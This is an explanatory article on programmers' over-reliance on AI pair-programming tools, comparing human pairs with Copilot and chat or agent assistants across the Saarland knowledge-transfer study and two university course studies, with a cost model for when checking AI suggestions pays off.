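# Over-reliance on AI pair programmers: benefits and risks for collaboration, skill and code

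## What pair programming does for people, and what over-reliance on an AI partner means

In pair programming, two people work on the same code at the same time, traditionally at one computer with one keyboard. One person, the driver, types while the other, the navigator, reads each line, looks for mistakes and thinks ahead about what the next function has to do and whether the design can handle the customer's next request. They switch roles every so often. Programmers took up the practice in the 1990s as part of Agile development, a family of methods for building software in short rounds with constant feedback, and teachers later brought it into university courses.

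Suppose the driver is writing a function that splits a restaurant bill. For a $10.00 bill and three people, it rounds each share to $3.33. The navigator points out that the shares add up to $9.99 and asks where the last cent goes. They talk for a minute and decide that the first person pays it, and the driver writes that into the code. The conversation kept a defect from reaching a customer. Both people now know how the billing code treats leftover cents, so either can fix it while the other is on vacation. If the driver had never handled money in code before, the driver also learned something. Researchers call this knowledge transfer, which means any attempt to close a gap in what a partner knows, by telling them or by working it out together.

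Since 2021, companies have sold AI coding assistants as a replacement for one of the two people in a programming pair. The code-hosting company GitHub, for example, advertises Copilot as "your AI pair programmer". Below, a human pair means two people programming together without an AI tool, and a human–AI pair means one person working with an AI assistant and no human partner. What someone gains or loses by switching from a human pair to a human–AI pair depends on what human pairs achieve, and the evidence on that is more mixed than enthusiasts for pairing suggest.

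### The record of human pairs

*On the Effectiveness of Pair Programming* (Dybå, Arisholm and colleagues, 2007) combined the results of 15 studies. The studies had from 12 to 295 participants, some of them students and some professionals, and graded code on different scales. Dybå and colleagues therefore standardized every result by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which puts differences in hours and differences in quality scores into the same unit. They compared pairs with people working alone on duration (the calendar time a task takes), effort (the person-hours it takes) and the quality of the finished product. On average, pairs finished sooner, produced better code and used more person-hours, and all three effects were moderate.

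A pair must finish in half the time of a solo programmer to avoid using extra person-hours, and pairs rarely do. *Is AI the better programming partner?* (Ma, Wu and Koedinger, 2023), a review comparing research on human and AI partners, cites an experiment in which pairs took 29% less time than people working alone. Two people working for 71% of the time use 42% more person-hours. *The Costs and Benefits of Pair Programming* (Cockburn and Williams, 2000) gives a much lower figure, about 15% more development time, and reports that pairing leads to better designs, fewer defects and stronger technical skills.

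Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who is pairing and on what tasks. Hannay, Dyba and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of pair programming*, returned to the question with a larger set of experiments and found a small gain in quality, a medium gain in speed and a medium increase in effort. According to Ma and colleagues' summary, pairs worked faster on simple tasks but wrote worse code, while on complex tasks they wrote better code but spent considerably more effort. Hannay and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, so the true averages are probably somewhat less favorable to pairing. Vanhanen points out in *A Systematic Mapping Study On PP* that only 5 of their 18 experiments used professionals, so most of this evidence is about students.

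The bigger limitation for a comparison with AI, though, is that Dybå and colleagues did not measure learning, knowledge transfer or teamwork. An assistant could match a human partner on speed, effort and quality, and a meta-analysis like theirs would not show whether the programmer had learned anything or whether anyone else on the team understood the code. Classroom studies fill some of the gap. Ma and colleagues list experiments in which students who paired got higher exam scores and were more likely to stay in the course, with the less skilled partner often learning the most.

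### The case for talking

The usual explanation for why two people would write better code than one is that they divide the work. The driver keeps the details of the current line in mind and the navigator keeps the plan, so neither has to hold both. If that were the whole explanation, an AI assistant would be a plausible substitute for the driver, and some researchers have proposed that it write the lines while the human navigates.

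But the division of labor may not matter much. Ma and colleagues describe work by Freudenberg and colleagues, who found that drivers and navigators think at much the same level of detail, and who credit the success of pairs to their conversation. On this account, pairs benefit from having to explain decisions aloud. A driver who means to round each share to the nearest cent has to say so, and may well notice the problem while saying it, before the navigator does. Human pairs spend about a third of their time mainly on communicating, by Ma and colleagues' count, and this forces both people to concentrate and give reasons. In another study they cite, student pairs who criticized each other's reasoning more often also had more success at debugging. That is a correlation, and better students may simply argue more, but it fits this explanation.

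There is a humbler mechanism too. People in pairs don't read their email. Someone is sitting next to them, and it would be rude.

An assistant requires none of this. A programmer can accept the rounding with one keystroke, without anyone stating or hearing a reason for it. Ma and colleagues raise the best counterargument themselves, which is that working out what to ask for, and whether the answer is right, may have some of the effect of explaining it to a colleague. In a study of Copilot users, programmers spent 22.4% of their time thinking about and verifying suggestions and another 11.56% writing prompts, the typed requests that tell the assistant what to produce, which is again about a third in total.

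That may be so, but the match in minutes is weaker evidence than it looks. A prompt usually states what the programmer wants but not why. Programmers verify the AI's suggestions silently, and Ma and colleagues concede that no second person is there to check them again. Most importantly, a programmer can skip both steps without anyone noticing, whereas a human navigator who hears no explanation tends to ask for one. An experiment at Saarland University has since found that programmers working with Copilot accept more of their partner's suggestions without checking them than people in human pairs do, as one would expect from the argument about talking.

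The argument is only about what a partner makes a person do by default. A programmer can still explain a plan to an assistant in full sentences, and a company could build an assistant that asks for reasons before it writes anything. Some developers would add that pairing benefits the whole team more than the two people at the keyboard, in which case even an assistant that asked many questions would not provide pairing's main benefit.

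### Three kinds of AI partner

"AI pair programmer" has meant three rather different products since 2021, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the others.

Inline completion came first, with Copilot. When a programmer starts to type a function or writes a comment describing it, the tool sends the surrounding code to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. The model's continuation appears in gray in the editor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to dismiss it. The programmer therefore makes a small decision every few seconds, usually about a line or a few lines, and moves between driving and reviewing without agreeing with anyone to change roles.

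Nearly all the work on human–AI pairs in Ma and colleagues' review concerns tools of this generation, and the results conflict. In one experiment, programmers with Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those without it. In another, Copilot users were no more likely to finish their tasks in the time allowed. A small experiment that compared Copilot with a human partner found that people added more lines of code with Copilot but deleted more of them in the next session. Ma and colleagues doubt that added lines measure productivity, since pressing Tab to accept a suggestion adds lines. As of 2023, they could find no study that compared a person working alone, a human pair and a human–AI pair.

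Chat assistants became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The programmer types a question in ordinary language, gets back an explanation, code or both, then copies the code into the project and asks a follow-up. A chat assistant can answer "why does this lose a cent?", which inline completion cannot do. Of the three, it comes closest to a tutor if the programmer chooses to use it that way.

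Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, spread widely from 2025. The programmer describes a whole task, and the agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, uses the error messages to try again, and returns a finished change with little step-by-step direction. Often that change takes the form of a pull request, a proposed change that other people review before it becomes part of the project. The programmer's role is closest to that of a reviewer who sees the work after it is finished, since they write little of the code, as a driver would, and don't watch it take shape, as a navigator would.

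Coding agents have overtaken chatbots among AI users in the large yearly survey run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with 66% working with agents and 63% with chatbots (*The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026). When asked how far they trust AI output at work, 48% of those who answered said they trust it when they can easily verify it (Stack Overflow, *Developer Survey 2026*, 2026). These figures don't represent all programmers because, as Our World in Data warns in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), people choose to take part, and frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

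Most experiments on human–AI pairs predate this shift, and the models inside the tools have improved enormously since, so results about how often an assistant produces wrong code go out of date quickly. Results about how much people talk and learn may remain valid for longer because they depend less on the model's accuracy, although an agent that does the entire task leaves its user even less to explain than Copilot did.

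### What counts as over-reliance

A suggestion from an assistant is right or wrong, and the programmer accepts it or rejects it. That gives four cases.

| | Programmer accepts | Programmer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion is right** | Time saved | Under-reliance: the programmer redoes work that was fine |
| **Suggestion is wrong** | The error enters the code; over-reliance, if the programmer skipped a check worth making | The error stays out |

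Over-reliance means accepting AI output without checking it when a check would have been worth the effort. The bottom-left cell is the easiest to study because an experimenter can plant a wrong suggestion and count who accepts it. But the cell doesn't match the definition exactly. For example, a programmer might read the assistant's bill-splitting function, test it on $10.00 and two people, get $5.00 each and accept it. The program now has a bug that loses a cent, but the programmer made a reasonable check, so this isn't over-reliance. Another programmer might accept code that charges credit cards and never read it. That is over-reliance even when the code happens to be right, because the definition concerns the decision to accept it unchecked.

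It also follows that we can learn very little from the share of suggestions a programmer accepts. If a tool is right 95 times in 100 and a programmer accepts 90 of the 100 suggestions, all 90 might be right, or they might include all five wrong ones, with ten right ones rejected. Ma and colleagues mention research in which the acceptance rate was the best predictor of how productive programmers felt. This is a little worrying, since programmers would feel equally productive in both cases.

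Teachers of programming used the term "over-reliance" before it was applied to AI assistants, to describe a student who lets their human partner do everything. Ma and colleagues report that such free-riding lowers both satisfaction and learning. The standard remedy is to make the two students switch roles regularly. This works partly because the partner who does all the work can object, a check that is missing when that partner is an AI assistant.

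Four other ideas sit close enough to over-reliance that people run them together.

Trust is a programmer's belief about how likely the output is to be right. Over-reliance is a behavior, and either can occur without the other. Someone facing a release deadline may merge code they distrust, while someone who thinks highly of an assistant may still run the tests every time because they take only ten seconds. So survey answers about trust, like the 48% above, don't measure how many people check the output.

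Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works. After two hundred good suggestions in a row, a programmer may only glance at the next one. Over-reliance often starts this way. Checking somewhat less closely is sensible when a tool has improved, but it becomes a problem when attention drops faster than the error rate.

Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of practice, as when a developer with ten years' experience can no longer write database queries from memory. Failure to acquire skill means finishing a task with AI help without learning what doing it alone would have taught, as when a student hands in a working query they could not have written without it. Both show up as poor performance without the AI tool, so that measure alone can't distinguish them. To identify deskilling, researchers also need to know how good the same person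 was before, and to identify failure to acquire skill, they need a similar group that did the same work without AI.

A student can test every suggestion, submit flawless work and still learn nothing. One experiment in Ma and colleagues' review followed 69 novices aged 10 to 17 through 45 Python exercises. Those with an AI code generator completed more tasks, faster and more correctly, but the two groups did not differ significantly on tests taken straight afterwards or later. The AI's help did no measurable harm to learning, but the better work was no sign of better understanding.

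### When a check pays

The definition of over-reliance depends on the phrase "worth its cost", which a short calculation can make more precise. Let p be the chance that the suggestion is right, d the chance that a check catches an error in a wrong suggestion, L the minutes saved by catching the error, and c the minutes the check takes.

A programmer who accepts without checking loses L whenever the suggestion is wrong, which comes to (1 − p) × L on average. A programmer who checks pays c every time, and still loses L when the suggestion is wrong and the check misses it: (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L on average. The difference between the two expected losses is (1 − p) × d × L. So a check pays when

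(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI suggestion has a 95% chance of being right, that a 3-minute check catches 80% of errors, and that a missed bug would take 120 minutes to track down later. Checking then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 120 = 4.8 minutes, more than the 3 minutes it takes, so it is worthwhile. If the chance of being right rises to 99%, checking saves only 0.01 × 0.8 × 120 = 0.96 minutes, less than it takes. With these values, the break-even point is roughly 97%. Going from 95% to 99% cuts errors to a fifth, and the value of looking for them falls in proportion. A programmer who checks less as the tools get better is therefore not necessarily over-relying on them.

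The formula is easy to misuse, mostly by choosing the wrong p. It should be the chance that this particular suggestion is right, and a tool's average can be a poor guide to that. An assistant might be right 99% of the time on routine code and 80% of the time on code where several processes run at once. For the second kind, the left side is 19.2 minutes, and skipping the check because the assistant is "nearly always right" is a mistake. In these terms, trust is the programmer's own estimate of p, and complacency tends to raise that estimate without new evidence about the case at hand.

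L varies even more. If the lost cent is in a payment system and takes a full working week (2,400 minutes) to fix, the left side is 19.2 minutes even at p = 0.99, and the check takes little time by comparison.

The share of errors a check catches, d, depends largely on the person. In the first example, with p at 0.95, suppose that a few years of accepting suggestions have weakened the programmer's skill until a check catches only 40% of errors. The check now saves an average of 2.4 minutes and takes 3. By the formula, the programmer is right to stop checking, and for any single suggestion that is true. But wrong suggestions keep coming at the same rate, and now all of them get through. A beginner who never acquired the skill starts out in that position. Losing the skill, or never gaining it, therefore makes wrong code harder to catch, even if the programmer never makes a decision that looks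 careless at the time.

The formula also counts only the errors that a check prevents. Reading unfamiliar code can teach a person something even when the code is fine, and that raises d for every later check. A three-minute check can therefore be worthwhile for a newcomer to a language or project well past the point where the arithmetic above makes it a waste of time.

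## The Saarland experiment: human pairs and Copilot users on the same task

If pairs benefit mainly from having to explain themselves, a programmer whose partner never asks for an explanation should accept more without questioning it. For *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Transfer in AI Pair Programming*, Welter, Schneider and colleagues, most of them at Saarland University in Germany, recorded 19 computer science students working on the same task, 12 in six human pairs and seven alone with GitHub Copilot. They searched what the students said for moments when someone needed to know something and noted how each one ended. In human pairs, 12% of these moments ended with the student accepting something without fully understanding it, compared with 28% with Copilot.

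### Two earlier attempts

Kuttal, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Trade-offs for Substituting a Human with an Agent in a Pair Programming Context*, ran a similar comparison before any AI assistant could serve as a programming partner. They used a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which hidden people control what participants believe is an autonomous machine. Eight students and six professional programmers wrote a tic-tac-toe game in Java with an on-screen avatar that spoke in a synthetic voice and edited their code. Two students operated the avatar from a script. Another 18 students did the same task in nine human pairs.

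After 40 minutes, the people working with the avatar had an average progress score of 66 out of 100, compared with 50 for the human pairs. Kuttal and colleagues found no significant difference in progress, code quality or confidence, but with nine pairs against 14 individuals, only a very large difference would have reached significance. The avatar could not explain its code. When participants asked, it replied, "Sorry, I'm not good at understanding logic," and one participant stopped asking such questions. Participants also ignored its warnings, such as "This might work. I'm not sure, though." Ignoring them did little harm, because the people behind the avatar knew the task well.

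Imai's 2022 experiment used the real Copilot. Participants wrote a Minesweeper game in Python, according to Welter and colleagues. They added more lines with Copilot but later deleted more of them. Imai only counted lines, whereas Kuttal and colleagues had studied what partners tell each other, but with a simulated tool.

### Eight missing functions

The Saarland students worked for 45 minutes on an unfinished password manager, a text-based program that lets several users store, change and delete passwords. It had about 400 lines of Python, including comments, in five files. Eight functions were missing. Two build text for the screen, such as a table of entries, and six read or change the database. Each came with its name, inputs and a comment explaining what it should do. The database functions used SQLAlchemy, a Python library that most of the Copilot group had never used, so they had something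 to learn. Welter and colleagues chose a task that Copilot could help with but not finish in a single suggestion, and told the students that nobody expected them to complete it.

The researchers randomly assigned 19 students to the two conditions. All were teaching assistants or active in the student council. The team wanted such students because they can communicate, so they may talk more than most programmers do. The human pairs could search the web but not use AI.

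At the time, Copilot only completed code inline, using Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, so the students had no convenient way to ask it a question. The seven Copilot users had to think aloud because the recordings would otherwise have captured only their typing.

### From talk to episodes

The measure builds on research at the Freie Universität Berlin into what professional pairs do. In his lecture slides *Pair Programming (PP)*, Prechelt describes more than 65 recorded sessions from 13 companies, in which developers worked on their own problems for one to three hours. He says people share knowledge in episodes, each of which concerns one topic and begins because someone needs to know something. That person may ask, the partner may explain unprompted, the two may work it out together, or one of them may work it out alone.

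Some pairs transfer knowledge much better than others. Zieris and Prechelt (2015), in *On knowledge transfer skill in pair programming*, found that efficient pairs explain one thing at a time, keep track of the topic and clear up difficult points in stages. Zieris and Prechelt (2018) report in *Observations on Knowledge Transfer of Professional Software Developers during Pair Programming* that experts also have to transfer knowledge for a session to be productive.

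To find the episodes, Welter and colleagues transcribed the recordings with speech-recognition software. Most students spoke German with English technical terms. An annotator then divided the transcripts into utterances, each a stretch of speech on one point that ended when the speaker paused or changed the subject, or when the other person started talking. The annotator picked out the utterances that helped someone learn something and, among these, the ones that opened an episode, such as a question or the start of an explanation. Each episode lasted until something the students said or did showed how it had ended.

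Episodes can contain other episodes. Suppose a student asks how to fetch a record from the database, and the partner's code fails because a package is missing. They spend four utterances installing the package and six on the original question, some before the interruption and some after. The package episode has a length of four and a depth of two. The database episode has a depth of one and a length of ten, because its length includes the package episode.

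The annotator also labeled each utterance with one of six topics that Kuttal and colleagues had used for their tic-tac-toe sessions: the code, the programming language, a bug, the editor, the task, or a working technique such as writing tests first. Each episode's topic was the most frequent one among its utterances.

### Understanding an answer and taking it on trust

In the Berlin scheme, an episode can end in four ways: the partners transfer the knowledge, give up, lose sight of the question, or decide that they don't need the answer. Welter and colleagues split the successful ending in two, because a person can accept an answer without understanding it.

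| How the episode ended | What happened | Human pairs (210 episodes) | Copilot users (126 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | The person who needed to know something understood it | 62% | 58% |
| Trust | The person accepted it without full understanding, relying on the source | 12% | 28% |
| Lost sight | The students moved on to something else and left the question open | 13% | 2% |
| Gave up | The students abandoned the question as too hard or too frustrating | 10% | 11% |
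| Unnecessary | The students decided they didn't need to know | 3% | 1% |

The differences in trust and lost sight are statistically significant, and the other three are not.

In the published example of a trust ending, a student with Copilot is working on code that gives a stored entry a new name and new information. The student wonders aloud whether the code works like this, reads through the assignment statements, and reaches session.commit. The student doesn't know whether that instruction belongs there but wants to try it, and the episode ends with the remark "If GitHub Copilot says so, it'll be right."

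A commit saves changes to the database permanently. Without it, the program shows the new name until it closes, then goes back to the old one the next time it starts. The same episode would have ended in assimilation if the student had looked up the instruction and said something like "so nothing is saved until I call this." Welter and colleagues give only short phrases as examples of assimilation, such as "I get it" or a rewording of the explanation. The code would have been the same, but a student who knows what a commit does can work out where else one is needed and explain to a colleague why it is there.

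Human pairs had their own characteristic failure, which was to drop a question without answering it. In one session, a student asks whether there is a function called something like "head", "tail" or "first". The partner says that there probably is one and that they will have to look it up. Then one of them starts typing something unrelated, and they never answer the question. This happened in about one episode in eight, and it is bad pairing by the Berlin researchers' account of efficient pairs.

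### Twice as many episodes, or the same number?

The human pairs averaged 35 episodes per session and the Copilot users 18, a statistically significant difference. Yet Welter and colleagues report in their abstract "a similar frequency of successful knowledge transfer episodes" in the two settings. The number of episodes per person was similar, at 17.5 for each of the 12 students in pairs (210 in total) and 18 for each of the seven Copilot users (126 in total). Welter and colleagues don't make this calculation, and they may have meant percentages, since 74% of the pairs' episodes and 86% of the Copilot users' ended in assimilation or trust.

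The earlier study by Kuttal and colleagues shows the same pattern. Their counts of knowledge transfer work out at about 84 per human pair and 40 per person working with the avatar, including the avatar's contributions. That is 42 per person in a human pair, against 40 with the avatar. They counted units smaller than whole episodes, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable, but in both the count per session roughly halves without a human partner. Participants could ask the avatar questions, so Copilot's lack of a chat window can't fully explain the drop.

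The per-person figure is the right one for a manager comparing the cost of two arrangements, because a pair uses two salaries. It is misleading for a programmer deciding how to spend the afternoon, since both members of a pair are present for all 35 episodes and the one who explains probably benefits too.

Per person, pairs reached assimilation a little under 11 times and Copilot users a little over 10 times, so the Copilot users came to understand about as many things. The two groups differed in the episodes that fell short of understanding. Each Copilot user accepted about five things on trust, against two for each person in a pair. Pairs dropped about two questions per person, while most Copilot users dropped none. One possible reading is that when a question gets tedious, two people drop it and one person with Copilot accepts the suggestion.

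The pairs also talked about a wider range of things. With Copilot, 84% of episodes were about the code the student was writing, compared with 61% in the pairs. The pairs spent 16% of their episodes on Python itself and 10% on the task, compared with 4% and 2% for the Copilot users. A human pair had about 14 episodes per session on something other than the code, and a Copilot user had about three. Welter and colleagues suspect that such topics tend to come up in casual conversation, which inline suggestions don't prompt because they are tied closely to the project's code.

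The pairs' episodes were also longer, with a median of 8 utterances against 6.5 for the Copilot users, though one would expect two people to take more turns than one person talking alone. In both groups, about a quarter of episodes started inside another episode.

### The forgotten commit

Copilot's suggestions did teach students things, and the best example is the commit instruction that puzzled the student above. Most of the Copilot group forgot to commit after changing the database, and in many cases Copilot then suggested the missing line. When students read it in one function, they realized that every other function that changes the database needed it too.

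The students saw that the lesson held beyond the function in which Copilot had suggested the line, which is better evidence of learning than someone saying "I get it". Copilot's suggestion also resembled what a good navigator does when mentioning something the driver didn't know to ask about. Researchers had previously assumed that only human partners pass on knowledge unprompted. However, Welter and colleagues don't report how many students were involved or how often the human pairs remembered the commit on their own, so we can't conclude that Copilot was better than a human partner at reminding students to commit.

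### Is less scrutiny over-reliance?

Welter and colleagues conclude that programmers tend to accept Copilot's suggestions "with minimal scrutiny", and warn about bugs and shallow learning. The result points that way, but it doesn't establish over-reliance, which would mean that students skipped checks that were worth the effort. The researchers did not record whether the suggestions students took on trust were right, and they did not grade the finished code. In the published example the suggestion was probably right, since code that changes a stored entry needs a commit. That student also wanted to run the code, which may well be a better check than reading it for someone who doesn't know the library.

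Mistakes also had no consequences for the students, since nobody was going to keep real passwords in this program. By the checking rule, even a check that took little effort was hardly worth making. Welter and colleagues list time pressure and the lack of consequences among the possible reasons for the trust they saw. Perhaps the same students would be more careful with a payment system, or perhaps they would keep the same habit. Finding out requires counting the errors in code that people accepted, as other researchers have done.

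Lack of understanding seems a better reason to worry about the trust endings. When a student in a human pair says "Fine with me" about something they don't understand, the partner who proposed it usually understands it or can at least try to explain it. A Copilot user who accepts a line without understanding it has no partner in the room who does.

The size of the difference is also uncertain. A single annotator labeled all 13 sessions. Four other reviewers helped cross-check a random sample, but Welter and colleagues don't say how often they agreed. By contrast, three researchers independently labeled a fifth of the transcripts from the tic-tac-toe sessions and agreed on at least 90% of the labels. The annotator must also have known which condition each transcript came from, because a person thinking aloud is easy to tell apart from a conversation.

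If Copilot users had taken things on trust at the same rate as the pairs, about 15 of their episodes would have ended that way instead of 35. The finding therefore rests on about 20 episodes, or three per Copilot session. A somewhat different definition of "full understanding" could change that number. The significance test also treats the 336 episodes as independent, although they come from only 13 sessions. Two unusually trusting students could account for much of the gap.

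Comparing a dialogue with a monologue can also bias the results. In conversation, people say "I get it" partly to be polite, and the annotator records assimilation. Someone working alone has nobody to reassure and may say only "fine" about a line they understand, which would make the pairs look more discerning than they were. A person working alone can also drop a question without saying it aloud. The recording then contains no lost-sight episode, and the Copilot sessions look more focused than they were. Welter and colleagues accept that thinking aloud misses some episodes and regard their findings as a lower bound. The factor of two deserves much less confidence than the direction of the trust result, which seems believable to anyone who has watched people use these tools and fits with how participants ignored the avatar's doubts in 2021.

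### How far the result carries over

The Copilot in this experiment is very different from the assistants of late 2026. Many of the pairs' extra episodes were short questions with quick answers, which a chat assistant can handle, so the gap in the number of episodes would probably shrink if students had one and used it. The trust result could move in either direction. A chat assistant can explain the commit, but only if the student asks. A coding agent would write all eight functions with every commit in place, which would improve the program but leave the student no other function in which to apply the lesson.

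The experiment may also underrate human partners. Prechelt complains that many studies of pairing use students and isolated tasks, with no larger software system to know about. *Explaining Pair Programming Session Dynamics from Knowledge Gaps* (Zieris and Prechelt, 2021) analyzed 26 recordings from nine companies and found that pairs mostly deal with gaps in their understanding of the particular system, and even out those differences before anything else. The password manager is a better test than an isolated puzzle, but it was new to both partners, so neither could explain it as a colleague who wrote the original code could have. Welter and colleagues suspect that Copilot would offer fewer useful reminders in companies, where it lacks internal knowledge. Coding agents that read the whole project have since weakened this point, although they still lack knowledge that was never written down.

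Finally, the Saarland team measured what students said during the session, not what they could do later. Gardella, Prather and colleagues (2026) tested later performance in *Fast and Forgettable*. Their 22 participants were novice or intermediate Python programmers. Each wrote short functions for 20 minutes with a human partner and 20 minutes with Copilot, which by then included a chat window. The researchers paid a bonus for balancing performance with understanding. A week later, everyone attempted the tasks again alone.

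Participants did significantly better with Copilot than with a human partner, but their performance also fell more on the retest after using Copilot. The steeper fall is not very informative because the first score included Copilot's work, so it is fairer to compare the two retest scores. Participants did somewhat worse on the tasks they had first done with Copilot, but the difference was not significant, and with 22 people it could easily be either a real loss or noise. They found the work less taxing with Copilot, and had stronger and more positive emotions with a human partner.

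## A university course compared: a classmate, an AI tool, or both

In both the Saarland study and the retest experiment by Gardella and colleagues, students had either a human partner or Copilot, never both. In an ordinary course, two classmates can also work together with an assistant open. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Will Your Next Pair Programming Partner Be Human?*, compared all three arrangements over a semester at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. Pairs with AI tools had the highest median score on class assignments, at 60, compared with 47.14 for pairs without AI and 33.33 for students working alone with AI.

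### Six assignments in a web development course

Thirty-nine undergraduates, 30 of them in their final year, took part between September and December 2024. They were taking an advanced course on building websites with HTML, CSS, JavaScript and frameworks such as React. They had been programming for a little over four years on average. All but two had used ChatGPT, but only six had ever done pair programming, so most were learning to pair while the researchers compared pairs with other arrangements.

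In the first five weeks, the students completed three assignments alone and without AI. The researchers then helped them set up Copilot for inline completion and gave them access to OpenAI's paid models through a chat website. Six more assignments followed, each due by the end of the class session. Each student did two in a pair without AI, two in a pair with AI tools, and two alone with AI tools, in random order. Some groups had three students instead of two. A grading program ran the code and scored its output.

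| Arrangement | Median score | Lowest and highest average on a single assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Human pair with AI tools | 60 | 41.33 to 60 |
| Human pair without AI | 47.14 | 31.11 to 66.75 |
| One student with AI tools | 33.33 | 28.21 to 48.57 |

### One significant difference

Lyu and colleagues ranked all the scores and used a Kruskal–Wallis test to check whether the ranks differed among the three arrangements. The test statistic was 6.69, which for three groups gives a p-value of about 0.035. If the arrangement had no effect, differences at least this large would occur about once in 28 tries.

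That test shows only that at least two of the arrangements differ. Lyu and colleagues then compared them two at a time with Dunn's test. Pairs with AI scored significantly higher than students working alone with AI, but no other difference was significant. Yet they write in their summary that pairs with AI outperformed both of the other groups. Dunn's test doesn't support that claim for pairs without AI. The medians of the two kinds of pairs are 13 points apart, but chance could account for that, and pairs without AI had the best average on any single assignment (66.75). The AI tools may well have helped the pairs, but a class of 39 is too small to show it unless the help was large.

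Students on both sides of the significant comparison had an AI tool, so the difference measures what a student who already has one gains from also having a human partner. The relevant comparison for replacing a classmate with AI is between human pairs without AI and students working alone with it. The pairs were ahead, 47.14 to 33.33, but not significantly.

The researchers also can't say whether AI helped students who worked alone, because no one worked alone without it on any of the six assignments. Students did work alone without AI on the three assignments from the first weeks, but those covered earlier material, and automatic grading only started with the fourth assignment.

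A human partner could raise scores simply because two students have twice the working time of one before a fixed end-of-class deadline. Both students are in the classroom anyway, so the teacher gets higher scores without extra class time, but has good reason to ask whether both students learned anything.

If two partners handed in one program and the analysis counted its score once for each, the sample looks larger than it is, which can make the p-value too low. Using the Kruskal–Wallis test usually has the opposite effect. It ignores that the same students appear in all three groups, which tends to make a real difference harder to detect. The p-value of 0.035 is close enough to the usual 0.05 cutoff that double counting could change whether the result is significant.

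### The assistant for syntax, the classmate for ideas

The students wrote a report after each week with a pairing assignment and answered open questions in the middle and at the end of the semester. Most of them went to the AI tools for syntax and quick explanations of basic concepts, and to their classmate to exchange ideas and decide on an approach. For example, a student building a to-do list page might ask the assistant how JavaScript removes an item from a list, and ask the classmate whether a deleted task should vanish at once or stay in a trash folder for a while. Unlike the first question, the second has no standard answer, so someone has to give reasons. Freudenberg and colleagues credit this kind of talk for the success of pairs.

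Students also said that AI tools evened out differences in skill. Two beginners could get stuck and have to wait for the professor or a teaching assistant. One student who had been in such a pair without AI asked the teachers to "please please please, let them have help from GenAI". In unequal pairs, a weaker student found it hard to keep up, while a stronger one said that early in the semester pairing felt like "almost doing an individual assignment". In one unequal pair with AI, the stronger student wrote code with Copilot while the partner used the chat assistant, and Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that the tools let both take part.

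It may equally be a sign that the two had stopped working together. The stronger student described the job as looking over Copilot's code and running the tests, which doesn't require a partner. The professional pairs that Zieris and Prechelt recorded closed gaps in knowledge together. A student who quietly asks the chat assistant about React also closes a gap, but the partner doesn't hear the question, and so doesn't learn what the other student is missing or get practice explaining it.

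Some students noticed this themselves. One wrote that AI made it harder to cooperate on the code, because it brings "a more individual conversation with AI" that requires an immediate response. Two people can talk while one of them types, but talking is much harder while one of them is reading a long answer in a chat window, and the other has nothing to do in the meantime.

The students solved this by using two screens. In one group, one student wrote code while the other looked up methods. Another pair kept the code on one laptop and the questions on the other. A third student liked that both partners could try different things at once, and a fourth praised Live Share, an editor extension that let two people work on separate parts of a bonus task. Lyu and colleagues treat these as clever adaptations, and they probably were clever ways to finish an assignment before the end of class. But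 several of these groups had stopped pairing and gone back to splitting the work. The researchers didn't record the sessions, so nobody knows how much the partners still talked.

Teachers can try to make the chat a shared activity instead. *Enhancing Programming Pair Workshops* (Petersson, 2025) describes courses at Örebro University in Sweden in which groups of two or three students paste a prompt written by the teacher into ChatGPT and then discuss the answer. Insecure students had often kept quiet before, but discussions started faster and were livelier once groups had an answer to evaluate. However, some students now valued the exercise less and said they could have just asked the teacher. Petersson suspects that a ready and presumably correct answer leaves less to discuss. Another workshop task addresses this by having students agree on what a piece of code does before they compare their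 reasoning with ChatGPT's. The paper is a teacher's account backed by course evaluations and does not measure outcomes, but any pair can easily change the order of the steps. Pairs can also easily change the number of assistants, and researchers at Virginia Tech have since compared partners who each have their own assistant with partners who share one.

Students also reported problems with wrong answers. One spent almost an hour on a bug that Copilot couldn't find, until ChatGPT spotted a missing space. By the end of the semester, that student was avoiding large Copilot suggestions because some were wrong. Another turned Copilot off after its errors caused so much confusion that the assignment stayed unfinished. One assignment used Svelte 5, a new version of a web framework with drastically changed syntax, and the tools kept suggesting outdated code. Students working alone with AI had to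 catch such errors themselves, which may be another reason for their low scores. Today's assistants make far fewer of these mistakes and can look up current documentation, so this part of the study is the most dated.

### Three kinds of Java class

The students at William & Mary said what they valued in a human partner, but the researchers didn't measure how strongly they felt they were collaborating in each arrangement. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) did measure this in a larger study, *The impact of AI-assisted pair programming on student motivation*, which followed 234 undergraduates in a Java web application course over the academic years 2023 and 2024. Some classes worked in human pairs, some worked individually, and in the rest each student paired with an AI assistant, GPT-3.5 Turbo in the first year and Claude 3 Opus in the second. Ma and colleagues could not find a three-way comparison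 of this kind in 2023.

The researchers measured motivation, anxiety about programming, the sense of collaboration and programming performance at three points in time. They found that:

- Students with an AI partner were more motivated than students working individually, with an effect size of d = 0.35, and less anxious. On both measures they were about level with students in human pairs.
- Students with an AI partner did better on programming tasks than both other groups.
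- Students in human pairs had the strongest sense of collaboration and of social presence, the feeling that someone is there with you.

The effect size d gives the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Here it was 0.35, a modest gain: the average student with an AI partner was more motivated than about 64% of the students working individually, where 50% would mean no difference. For the other results, Fan and colleagues' summary gives p-values below 0.001, which make chance an unlikely explanation but don't measure how large the differences were.

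Those p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to the three conditions, not individual students. Students in a class share an instructor, a time slot and a mood, so a better instructor in one AI class would benefit all its students. The number of independent units is therefore closer to the number of classes than to the 234 students. Even if every student counted separately and the groups were equal in size, comparing two groups of 78 with d = 0.35 would give a p-value of about 0.03. The reported p-value for motivation is smaller, most likely because the researchers measured each student repeatedly.

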